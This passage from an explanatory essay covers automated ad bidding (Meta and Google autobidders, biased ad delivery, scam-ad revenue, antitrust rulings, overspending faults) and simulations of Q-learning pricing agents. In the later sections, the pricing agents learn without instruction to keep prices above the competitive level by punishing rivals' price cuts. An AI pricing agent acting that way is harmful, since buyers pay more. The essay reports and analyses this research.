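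More direct evidence comes from Meta, which now offers a setting called Incremental Attribution that directs a campaign toward conversions Meta predicts the ads will cause. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* reports Meta's figure of an average 46% gain in incremental conversions over campaigns run as usual. If both kinds of campaign cost the same, the usual ones caused almost a third fewer conversions than the same money could have. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* gives an average improvement of 20% among advertisers testing the feature. Both figures come from a company promoting its product, and the gap between them is a reason not to rely on either. Still, both point in the same direction as the older experiments.

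### Side effects that no advertiser requested

An agent that looks for cheap conversions also determines who learns of a job or a product. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues give the example of a campaign aimed at all women aged 18 to 54. If another advertiser bids high for mothers in that group, the campaign reaches fewer mothers, though nobody running it decided to leave them out.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker measured such an effect in a study published in 2019. They ran an ad for science and technology careers in 191 countries, open to both men and women, and over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad clicked on it at least as often as men, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. The gap arose because other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so software designed to make a budget go further bought more views from men.

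Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues found a second cause the same year, in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They kept the target audience the same and changed only the ad. In the most extreme cases, men made up about 90% of the people shown ads for lumber jobs, and women about 85% of those shown ads for supermarket cashier jobs. The researchers also tried images so transparent that software could read them but people could not see them. The skew remained, so Facebook's predictions about who would respond were producing it before any user had reacted to the picture.

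Meta's main correction, the Variance Reduction System, came out of a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department and started with housing ads in January 2023. It compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts the bids to narrow differences by sex and estimated race. Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in 2025 and found that it narrowed the differences. It also raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget showed the ad to fewer people. The settlement allows this because it limits the differences but sets no minimum for total reach. In the Netherlands, which the settlement doesn't cover, the national human rights institute ruled in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex.

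Scam ads show a worse side effect of the same kind of personalization. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents in an article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

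According to the documents, people who click on a scam ad are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system selects ads to match a user's interests. This can happen without anyone programming the system to look for victims, because it treats a click on a fake investment offer as evidence of interest in investments, just as it treats a click on a shoe ad as evidence of interest in shoes. The article gives no figure for how many more scam ads these people see, so there is less evidence for the size of the effect than for the mechanism.

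Other parts of the story were human decisions. Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, it charged likely scammers more to win an auction, which reduced the number of scam ads but earned Meta more from each one that ran. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

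Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected number. He said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the higher charges had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

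Rhode Island sued Meta on October 22, 2026, alleging that it profits from scam ads, after similar suits by the Consumer Federation of America in April and Santa Clara County, California, in May (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state also alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. In September, Meta had asked a court to dismiss a suit over scam ads, arguing that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

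Better measurement of incremental conversions wouldn't solve these problems. Nearly every payment to a scammer is incremental, since the victim would not have sent the money without the ad. An agent that bid for job applications caused by its ads would still buy more views from men if those views cost less.

### Bidding on the conversions an ad causes

The obvious remedy for the advertiser's own problem is to give the agent Y(1) − Y(0) as its measure of value. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the agent has to estimate the difference by comparing people who are shown the ad with people who are not. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) proposes building randomization into ad buying and using the results to model how the ad's effect varies between people and over time.

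The effect also depends on which ads a person has already seen. *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Rewards* (2022) points out that showing an ad again within a short time may add little or even do harm, and that one purchase may result from several earlier ads. Learning the effect costs money, because the agent has to bid high enough to win an auction before it can find out what winning was worth.

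Ordinary campaign records are a poor substitute for randomization. Gordon and colleagues (2022) attribute this more to missing data than to weak models. To work out why one person saw an ad and a similar person didn't, an analyst would need details of each auction that platforms typically don't keep. Storing them for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive.

With Meta's Incremental Attribution, advertisers don't each have to run an experiment. Meta has trained a model on thousands of past campaigns and uses it to make predictions for new ones, so no one in a new campaign has to go without the ad. Because the predictions are based on other companies' campaigns, they may be good for a typical online shop but poor for an unusual one.

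By the end of 2025, seven months after launch, the feature had reached a multi-billion-dollar annual run-rate, according to PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains*. Even $9 billion would be less than 4% of Meta's annualized ad revenue at that point, so advertisers were still optimizing most of their spending for other goals.

In May 2025 Google cut the minimum budget for an incrementality test from about $100,000 to $5,000, according to Search Engine Land's *Google makes incrementality testing easier, cheaper, and faster*. Advertisers can set up these tests themselves for video, Discovery and Demand Gen campaigns, but PPC Land's *Google lowers incrementality testing threshold to $5,000 for advertisers* notes that they must go through a Google representative for search, shopping or Performance Max. Google recommends tests that it rates "High" for feasibility,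 but even those have a 10% to 40% chance of being inconclusive.

An ad's effect is hard to measure because it is small compared with the ordinary variation in what people buy. Suppose one person in 200 buys without the ad, and the ad actually raises purchases by 5%, the median in experiments at Facebook. Suppose also that the experiment has 7.3 million people, the median size at Facebook, split evenly between a control group and a test group in which everyone sees the ad. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that Meta reports results with a 90% interval. In this example, the interval would run from about 3.3% to 6.7%, so even an experiment this large leaves the cost of each sale the ad caused uncertain by a factor of two.

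An autobidder needs much finer information because it has to decide which people to bid for. If it divides the same 7.3 million people into 100 equal segments, the typical interval for a segment runs from −12% to +22%, which is almost useless. The autobidder can estimate total purchases in the segment's test group to within about 12%, but it needs to know how many of those purchases the ads caused, and its data on that is poor.

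Acting on the bad data can mislead the advertiser again, because an agent that maximizes a noisy estimate of the right goal tends to pick options whose value was overestimated. Suppose the true lift is 5% in all 100 segments and the agent moves its budget to the ten with the highest measured lift. Their measured lift will average about 23%, purely by chance, but their true lift will still be 5%.

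Statisticians deal with this by pulling extreme results back toward what earlier evidence suggests. Google's *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* describes a version that adds historical campaign data to each study, so the study can run with a smaller budget and fewer conversions. The smaller the test, the more the result depends on the earlier data. Search Engine Land argues that advertisers should trust this approach because Smart Bidding, which they are happy with, also starts from past data. That is a weak argument, because an advertiser can be happy with an agent that gets credit for sales it didn't cause.

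A test of the whole campaign is more reliable, and an advertiser can use it to work out how much to discount the reported conversions and therefore how far to raise the return target. The agent will then spend less, but it will still choose group A over group B.

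## Autobidders run by the platform that sells the ads

An advertiser that uses Google's Smart Bidding or Meta's Advantage+ leaves its bidding to the company it is buying from. That company predicts what each ad is worth to the advertiser, chooses the bid, runs the auction and keeps the payment, or a share of it when the ad appears on another publisher's site. The advertiser wants sales at the lowest possible price, but the company earns more when prices are higher, so it has a conflict of interest even if it never exploits its control over the bidding and the auction.

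In a 2020 report, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that platforms with market power might use automated bidding "to extract more rent from advertisers" (quoted in Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?*, 2023). The authority also found that at least 90% of Facebook's UK advertisers used the platform's default bidding option, which didn't let them set a maximum bid.

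### A price rise that leaves the average unchanged

Suppose 100 conversions are for sale at prices spread evenly between $0 and $1, and an advertiser has told its agent to keep the average cost at or below 50 cents. The agent can buy all 100 for $50, which meets the target exactly. The platform then quietly sets a minimum price of 40 cents. The 40 cheapest conversions now cost 40 cents each, so buying all 100 would push the average above 50 cents. The agent lowers its top bid from $1 to 80 cents and buys 80 conversions for $40.

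The advertiser's report shows an average cost of 50 cents before and after. It also shows 20 fewer conversions, but conversions always vary with the season, the ads and the competition. To trace the drop to the minimum price, the advertiser would need records of individual auctions.

The platform loses $10 in this example, so it would have no reason to impose the minimum price on an advertiser with a target. An advertiser with only a budget is easier to exploit. A budget of $40 buys about 89 conversions without the minimum price and 80 with it. The platform collects $40 either way, but with the minimum price it has about nine more ads to sell to someone else.

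### The commitment argument

In *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), two Google researchers, make the case for using an average target even when the advertiser wants profit. In their model, the platform announces a minimum price, the advertiser chooses either an average target or a maximum price per conversion, and the platform can then change the minimum before it runs the auction.

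An advertiser that states a maximum price tells the platform exactly what it is willing to pay. In a second-price auction, this is safe as long as the rules stay the same. But a platform that can change the rules earns the most from this advertiser by raising the minimum price to the stated maximum. An advertiser that expects this will state a lower maximum and buy fewer ads.

With an average target, the platform receives the target multiplied by the number of conversions. It can earn more only by delivering more conversions, and raising the minimum price would reduce their number. The platform therefore has no reason to break a promise to set no minimum.

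The table applies this to the same 100 conversions, assuming each is worth $1 to the advertiser and no one else is bidding.

| Advertiser's instruction and platform's response | Conversions | Average cost | Advertiser's profit | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of $1, no minimum price | 100 | $0.50 | $50 | $50 |
| Maximum of $1, minimum raised to $1 | 100 | $1.00 | $0 | $100 |
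| Maximum cut to $0.50 in self-defense, minimum raised to $0.50 | 50 | $0.50 | $25 | $25 |
| Average target of $0.50, no minimum price | 100 | $0.50 | $50 | $50 |
| Average target of $0.50, minimum raised to $0.40 | 80 | $0.50 | $40 | $40 |

If the advertiser distrusts the platform, both sides earn twice as much with the target as with the maximum price. Mehta and Perlroth prove that the advertiser still prefers a target when there are competing bidders, if the platform can set a separate minimum price for each ad and each bidder. The platform doesn't always gain from targets, and they give an example in which it earns more when advertisers state a maximum price.

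Only the advertiser's belief matters here, so an honest platform that advertisers distrust would have the same reason to offer targets. Mehta and Perlroth note that their model covers a single encounter. In practice, advertisers return every day, can run experiments and may rely on outside audits, which makes it harder for a platform to change its rules unnoticed.

A more serious gap in the model is its assumption that the platform, which may cheat on the minimum price, still runs the bidding software faithfully and counts conversions correctly. If the platform's revenue is the target multiplied by the number of conversions, it earns as much from each extra conversion it credits as from a real sale. An advertiser that chooses a target because it doesn't trust the auction therefore has to trust the platform's measurement, and credited conversions are often sales that would have happened anyway.

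### What the courts found about Google

On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta (not the researcher above) ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. Google did this mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The judge also examined ad prices and found that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level", a line that appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's courtroom slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

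Google did this by adjusting the auction. One adjustment, called squashing, raised the runner-up's score, so the winner had to pay more to beat it. Google also charged more for larger ad formats, and it sometimes swapped the top two ads when their scores were close, which gave advertisers a reason to bid higher to protect their position. The judge found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuation. He also found that advertisers were getting less information than before about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching.

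These findings support two premises of the commitment argument, that a platform can change its auction to raise prices and that advertisers may struggle to notice. They don't show that Smart Bidding bid too much, because the judge ruled on the auction, not the bidding software.

On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in a separate case that Google had illegally monopolized two markets in the technology behind ads on other companies' websites: ad servers, which publishers use to manage their ad space, and ad exchanges. She also found that Google had illegally tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. One of the policies at issue, Last Look, let AdX see the best price from rival exchanges before it bid. Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that such policies led to publishers being overcharged. The judge rejected the government's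 claim of a third monopoly, in ad networks for advertisers, so the ruling is mostly about harm to publishers and rival exchanges.

Project Bernanke is a closer example of the conflict of interest in autobidding, but what is publicly known about it comes mostly from allegations. In a suit filed in December 2020, Texas and other states alleged that Google used records of past bids on its exchange to adjust the bids of advertisers who bought through its own tools. They said Google sometimes paid publishers less than the second-highest bid, pooled the difference and used it to win auctions its advertisers would otherwise have lost. Google acknowledged that the project existed but denied wrongdoing. If the states are right, the main victims were publishers and competing buying tools, and some of Google's advertisers may have gained.

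Neither judge broke up Google. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to order Google to sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system. He limited exclusive distribution deals and required Google to share some data with rivals and disclose material changes to its ad auctions, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed, seeking stronger remedies.

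On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected a forced sale of AdX and a possible later sale of part of DFP. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reports that she also rejected a proposal to make the code for DFP's final auction open source. Her remedies last six years, apply worldwide and require AdX to send real-time bids to competing ad servers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026).

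Publishing the auction code would have come closest to solving the commitment problem because outsiders could have checked the rules, but it would have covered only ads on other companies' websites. The disclosure duty in the search case is weaker, since advertisers can learn from it that Google has changed its auction but would still have to work out what the change costs them.

### Meta's overspending in 2023 and 2024

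On a Sunday in April 2023, between about 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time, Meta's system spent more than twice the daily limits of many advertisers. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* reported losses from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. Meta blamed "a technical issue". Its staff told agencies to expect refunds for spending above the daily limit but probably not for spending within it, even if the ads had led to almost no sales.

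The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024) reports that on Valentine's Day 2024, Meta's Advantage+ spent about 75% of the daily budgets of two of an agency's clients in under two hours. The price of a thousand views rose from less than $28 to roughly $250, and the ads brought in almost no revenue. The agency said that the software repeatedly exceeded its cost limits afterward. Meta said in April that it had fixed "a few technical issues" and that the system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers.

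Marketing Brew's *'It can crush our business'* (2024) reports further complaints. The co-founder of a supplement brand says that a campaign that usually spent about $280 an hour spent $6,000 in a single hour. Another marketer says that in August 2024 a fashion campaign suddenly switched from targeting younger people on Instagram to targeting people over 65 on Facebook, few of whom bought anything. Meta denied that such cases reflected a wider problem and said disruptions had become less frequent.

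The broken spending limits look like a fault, because a limit is one of the agent's instructions and software that followed its instructions better would have stopped in time. Meta's tools have also failed in ways that cost Meta money. According to AdExchanger, they prevented some advertisers from increasing their spending just before Black Friday in 2022. A fault may also have caused the extreme prices of February 2024, because Meta's software bids for many competing advertisers and one error could raise all their bids at once.

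The switch to older users is harder to classify. PPC Land's *Meta's AI advertising gamble* describes a similar pattern as "the AI pursuing the wrong objective function", because older people click more often. That would be a misspecified objective if the campaign was set to seek clicks, but if it was set to seek purchases, the objective was right and the software predicted badly. The marketer didn't know whether the change was a bug or intentional.

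None of these reports contains evidence that Meta overspent on purpose. The conflict of interest is clearer in what happened afterwards, because a platform has less reason than its customers to quickly resolve a fault that brings it revenue. Meta held the money while advertisers tried to reach a support staff that it had cut heavily, and the agency from the Valentine's Day case waited almost a month for its refund.

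### Leaving, better predictions and outside tools

Advertisers can stop using a platform's agent, and some did. The Valentine's Day agency went back to buying Facebook ads by hand, which it said took perhaps 10 to 20 extra minutes to set up, but those ads still went through Meta's auction. Leaving Meta altogether is harder. The supplement brand moved money to influencers on TikTok, while another buyer told Marketing Brew that for his level of spending "there's no other place to go but Meta". The search ruling also suggests that too few advertisers leave to keep prices down, since Google could not have raised them profitably otherwise.

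A better defense of platform-run bidding is that platforms predict sales more accurately than advertisers can. Campaign Asia reports a Meta analysis of over a million US campaigns, in which Advantage+ shopping campaigns returned an average of $4.52 per dollar spent on ads, 22% more for first-time users. These figures come from Meta, which sells the ads, and don't measure how many of the sales the ads caused. Even a real gain of 22% wouldn't rule out higher prices. If better predictions raised the value of each ad by 40% and the platform raised its price by 15%, the advertiser's return would still rise about 22%.

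An advertiser can also hire an agent from another company, as many do for ads on the open web. That agent doesn't profit from the auction, but it may have a conflict of interest if its fee depends on how much the advertiser spends. It also has less data than the platform. Bergemann and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the world's digital ad revenue comes from ads on the platforms' own sites, where competing marketers can't get the platforms' data. In the figures they cite, Google earned $191 billion from ads on its own sites and $33 billion from placing ads elsewhere. Outside agents therefore protect advertisers better on the open web, which is the smaller part of the market.

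### Managed campaigns and product prices

Shoppers who never use the platform may also pay more because of these arrangements. Bergemann and colleagues model several firms that sell both through their own shops and through a platform. Shoppers on the platform see one sponsored offer and can look up every firm's shop price. The platform knows exactly what each shopper would pay for each product, so the sponsored offer's price can be tailored to the shopper. It can't exceed the firm's shop price, though, or the shopper would buy from the shop instead. Other customers visit only one shop and pay its listed price.

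A firm therefore has a reason to raise its shop price, because a higher shop price lets it charge more on the platform. An auction for the sponsored slot limits this incentive. When one firm raises its shop price, a rival that wins the slot can charge the shopper more without losing the sale, so the rival bids more and the first firm's ads become more expensive.

In a managed campaign, the platform charges each firm a fixed fee regardless of rivals' bids, and chooses the sponsored product and its price. If a rival cuts its shop price, the platform immediately lowers the sponsored price to match, so the cut attracts no shoppers on the platform. Firms therefore have less reason to keep their shop prices low.

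The table shows the results of the paper's equations for a case where half the customers are on the platform, production costs nothing, and each customer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

| How the platform sells the sponsored slot | Shop price with two firms | Shop price with three firms |
|---|---|---|
| No platform | $50 | $50 |
| Auction | $59 | $55 |
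| Managed campaign | $73 | $77 |
| Managed campaign that can't react to shop prices | $59 | $43 |

With two firms, 27% of shop customers buy under a managed campaign, compared with 41% under an auction. The firms and the platform together earn as much as if one company owned them all. The firms don't keep the extra profit, because the platform charges each of them everything it earns beyond what it could earn by refusing to join. The last row shows Bergemann and colleagues' proposal to bar the platform from reacting to shop prices. That row assumes the platform otherwise sets prices as before, although it might choose differently under such a rule.

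The result depends on the platform setting the price in the ad, but most automated campaigns choose bids, audiences and ads rather than prices. Bergemann and colleagues reply that a platform can produce a similar effect by choosing which of a firm's products to show, such as a cheaper one to people who have stopped clicking. That is plausible for a retailer with a large catalog, but much less so for a firm with one product at one price. The paper is purely theoretical, so it shows how managed campaigns could raise shop prices but doesn't measure whether they have.

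## How reinforcement learners reach prices above the competitive level

In the managed-campaign model, one platform sets every sponsored price. Prices can also rise when each seller runs its own program, with no common owner and no messages between the programs. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which sellers use Q-learning.

### What a Q-learning seller does each round

A Q-learning seller's situation, or state, is usually the set of prices that all sellers charged in the last round. Its action is the price it charges now, and its reward is its profit in this round. The program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit still to come if the seller charges that price now and the price with the highest estimate in every later round.

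The estimates start as guesses. After each round, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new state)

The learning rate α sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much a dollar in the next round counts compared with a dollar now.

In the earlier example, two sellers have a competitive price of 4 and a monopoly price of 6. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and both sellers have been charging 6. Earning 36 a round forever is worth 36 / (1 − 0.95) = 720, so suppose one seller's cell for charging 6 again holds 720 and its cell for 4.50 holds 700. That seller now tries 4.50 while its rival stays at 6, and earns 40.50. Suppose its highest estimate in the new state, where it has just charged 4.50 and its rival 6, is 690. The program computes 40.50 + 0.95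 × 690 = 696, and the cell for 4.50 moves from 700 to 0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × 696 = 699.4.

The estimate for undercutting went down, even though undercutting had just earned 4.50 more than staying at 6, because the state that followed was valued at only 690. That value is low because the rival has tended to answer price cuts with cuts of its own. Undercutting is the worse choice whenever the state that follows is worth less than about 715, and even a mild response, such as two rounds at the competitive price before both sellers return to 6, is enough to bring it below that.

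Q-learning sellers sometimes pick a price at random, because a program that always chose the best-looking price would never test the others. In the best-known experiments, the chance of a random price after t rounds is e^(−βt). When β is four millionths, that chance is 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

Sellers can't settle on high prices while a rival is still choosing at random, because a random rival doesn't respond to what the other seller charges. If the rival's prices average 5, the best reply in the example is 4.25, close to the competitive price. A seller can only learn that undercutting brings retaliation once its rival has become fairly predictable.

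### The 2020 experiment

The standard demonstration is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers with a unit cost of 1 set prices at the same time, round after round. Each shopper buys from one of them or buys nothing, and the share who buy from seller 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

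The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 0.25 reflects how much tastes differ. In this market, 94% of shoppers buy something at the competitive price of about 1.47, and 73% do at the monopoly price of about 1.92.

Each seller could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remembered only the last round, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed and ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment. A session counted as finished when the price each seller estimated to be best in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds.

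Nearly all sessions finished, but slowly, taking from about 400,000 rounds to several million depending on how much the sellers explored. With exploration at the middle of its range, sessions took 850,000 rounds on average. The average profit gain index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the combinations.

In the combination that the paper examines most closely, the index averaged 0.85. If both sellers charged the same price, this would correspond to a price of about 1.77, 20% above the competitive level and about two-thirds of the way from there to the monopoly price. But the sellers settled on the same price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37% they settled on different prices, and in the rest prices cycled, usually every two rounds.

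These sellers had learned to respond to each other almost as profitably as possible. In half the sessions, neither could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. Across all sessions, the average seller earned about 0.2% less than it could have.

### Forcing one seller to cut its price

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had ended, then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round. After that, both sellers followed their learned strategies.

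When both sellers had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The first seller also kept its price low in that round, although it was free to raise it and its rival's last price had been high. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

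After a small forced price cut, both sellers went even lower in the next round before returning to high prices. This is the best evidence that the return involves punishment, because a stable system that was merely drifting back after a disturbance would not be expected to move further away first.

The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment needs to deter price cuts. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, the profit gain index fell to 0.16. The index was also low when the sellers had no memory of past prices and so couldn't respond to a cut. The spacing of the 15 prices alone can produce an index of 0.12, so both results are close to the competitive level.

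Forcing one seller to cut its price can reveal whether its rivals punish price cuts, but *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can also sustain high prices without punishment. Testing only for retaliation would miss those cases. Whether either kind of pricing should be called collusion is a separate question.

Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original Fortran code into Python and again found profit gains of 70% to 90% and price wars after a forced price cut, so the original finding does not rest on a programming error. Since the replication used the same kind of seller in the same market, it adds little evidence about whether other sellers in other markets would do the same.

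### Sellers that take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same instant. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) simulated two Q-learning sellers that took turns setting prices, each keeping its price fixed during the other's turn. Their products were identical and cost nothing to make, so the seller with the lower price, p, got every customer and sold 1 − p units. Each seller chose its price based only on its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one-sixth, each seller's Q-table had just 49 cells.

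In 667 of 1,000 runs, after 500,000 rounds, profits were above the competitive level and neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of these runs, both sellers charged the monopoly price of 0.5. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices fell for a few rounds and then jumped back to 0.5. The seller that had cut its price lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

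With 25 possible prices, almost no run ended in a stable pair of strategies. Instead, prices fell in small steps until one seller raised its price sharply, and then they began falling again. The same seller always made the increase. Each time, it lost customers while its rival was still cheaper, so it earned less than the rival, which benefited from the higher prices without that loss. Average profits were still above the competitive level. Economists have seen similar cycles in petrol prices.

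Klein has sellers take turns setting prices, and argues that competing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same moment. Calvano and colleagues, whose sellers set prices simultaneously, object that taking turns commits each seller to its price for a while, which may itself make coordination easier, and that software can change a price almost at once. High prices appeared in both set-ups, so the timing of moves doesn't explain them.

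### More sellers and less predictable markets

Calvano and colleagues changed their market in one respect at a time and measured the effect.

| Change | Average profit gain index |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.50 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| Small random swings in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random swings in demand | 0.70 |
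| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Products are perfect substitutes | Above 0.77 |

Some of the drop in the index with more sellers comes from poorer learning. Each table has 3,375 cells with two sellers, around 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. With more exploration, three sellers reached an index of about 0.75, so the drop to 0.64 overstates how much a third seller protects buyers.

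Random entry did the most to bring down high prices. The entering seller stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, which is short for programs that need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Punishments became mild, a sizable share of price cuts became profitable, and fewer than one session in ten ended with both sellers playing best replies to each other.

The table doesn't cover cases where one seller's costs change without its rivals knowing, which is common in real markets. When a rival cuts its price, a program that sees only prices can't tell whether the rival is undercutting or its supplier has become cheaper. Calvano and colleagues say this could make high prices harder to sustain, but they didn't test it. They also changed one condition at a time, so the table doesn't show what would happen in a market that combined four sellers, unstable demand and frequent entry.

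None of these markets has a known final round. In theory, a known final round would undo the high prices. Nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so both sellers would cut then regardless of earlier prices. That removes the punishment for a cut in the round before it, and so on back to the start. But a seller whose table records only the previous round's prices can't learn to treat the final round differently, because it uses the same row for the same prices in every round. The argument would apply only to a program that also tracked how many rounds were left.

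The amount of exploration also affects prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not reach high prices.

### Years of learning, and faster learners

If a round lasts an hour, 850,000 rounds take 97 years, or about eight years if a round lasts five minutes. Few markets stay the same for even eight years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before learning ends, and that firms can train their programs in a simulation, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computer time.

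Training in advance helps less than it does in chess, because what a seller learns depends on the rival it trained with. When the researchers paired trained sellers from different sessions, the profit gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time of 97 years, which could still be nearly a decade.

Q-learning is slow because it corrects its table of estimates one cell at a time. Correcting the estimate for a price of 1.78 doesn't change the estimate for 1.74. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so each correction also shifts the estimates for similar prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested one such method, soft actor-critic, in the same two-seller market. One network, the critic, estimates what each price is worth. Another, the actor,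 uses those estimates to set prices, which can take any value in a range instead of one of 15. The program experiments more where its estimates are less certain, instead of exploring uniformly.

These sellers could settle on high prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly price changes. That is much closer to the couple of years over which margins rose in German petrol retailing, where stations change prices about once an hour. But the faster learners were less reliable. The rival's learned response made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of Frick's tests. In the rest, the cut was profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a percent, which a seller would need a great deal of data to notice.

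Frick also drops the discount factor and has sellers maximize their average profit per round. With a discount factor of 0.95 and hourly rounds, a dollar earned this time tomorrow is worth 29 cents today, and no real firm is that impatient. More patient sellers should find high prices easier to keep up, since they care more about future punishment. Q-learning can't make use of this because it stops learning properly when the discount factor gets very close to 1. Maximizing average profit avoids that problem.

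All these experiments pair two copies of the same program, which probably makes coordination easier. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, describes an experiment with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the table's values. Two deep Q-learners raised prices sooner than two ordinary Q-learners but ended with lower profits. When a deep Q-learner faced an ordinary one, it exploited its slower rival, and the two did not settle on high prices together. This is consistent with the finding that fully trained Q-learners are hard to exploit, because a fast learner can exploit a slow one long before the slow one finishes training. Results for identical pairs are therefore a poor guide to a market where sellers buy their software from different vendors.

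### Platform rules that reward a price cut

High prices last in these simulations because undercutting is unprofitable, and a marketplace can change that by choosing which sellers its shoppers see. Klein describes work by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest in which a platform displays a Q-learning seller prominently for longer when the seller appears to undercut a shared high price. In their simulations, this improved competition and benefited both shoppers and the platform.

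The duopoly example shows why the length of the spell matters. Undercutting a rival's price of 6 earns an extra 4.50 in the first round. If both sellers then spend two rounds at 4, the undercutter loses 4 in each, or about 7.4 after discounting, so the cut doesn't pay. If the platform lists the undercutter first during those two rounds, and this adds 2 per round to its profit, its loss falls to about 3.7 and the cut pays. To do this, the platform needs to know only the sellers' prices, not their costs or software.

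A platform may not want lower prices, though. In the example, a 15% commission on sales earns it 9.60 a round when both sellers charge 4 and 10.80 when they charge 6. With a fixed fee per unit, it would prefer the lower price because the sellers would sell 16 units instead of 12. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found a case where the platform's interests match the shoppers', but whether they match depends partly on the platform's fees.

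Regulators could also restrict the programs themselves. In Klein's market, requiring both sellers to change prices at the same time would prevent high prices, because neither could respond to the other. But the sellers in the 2020 experiment did so and still reached high prices by using prices from the previous round, so the rule would also have to stop programs from using past prices. Klein warns that a complete ban on using rivals' prices could backfire with simpler software. A program that ignores its rivals can underestimate how many customers a price increase will lose, and so set its price too high.

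## Whether learned high prices are collusion

Buyers pay the same high price whether the sellers are colluding or have merely failed to learn that undercutting would be more profitable. If they have failed to learn this, a seller with better software would undercut the others, and prices would fall. But if the sellers have learned to punish price cuts, better software might make the high prices more stable.

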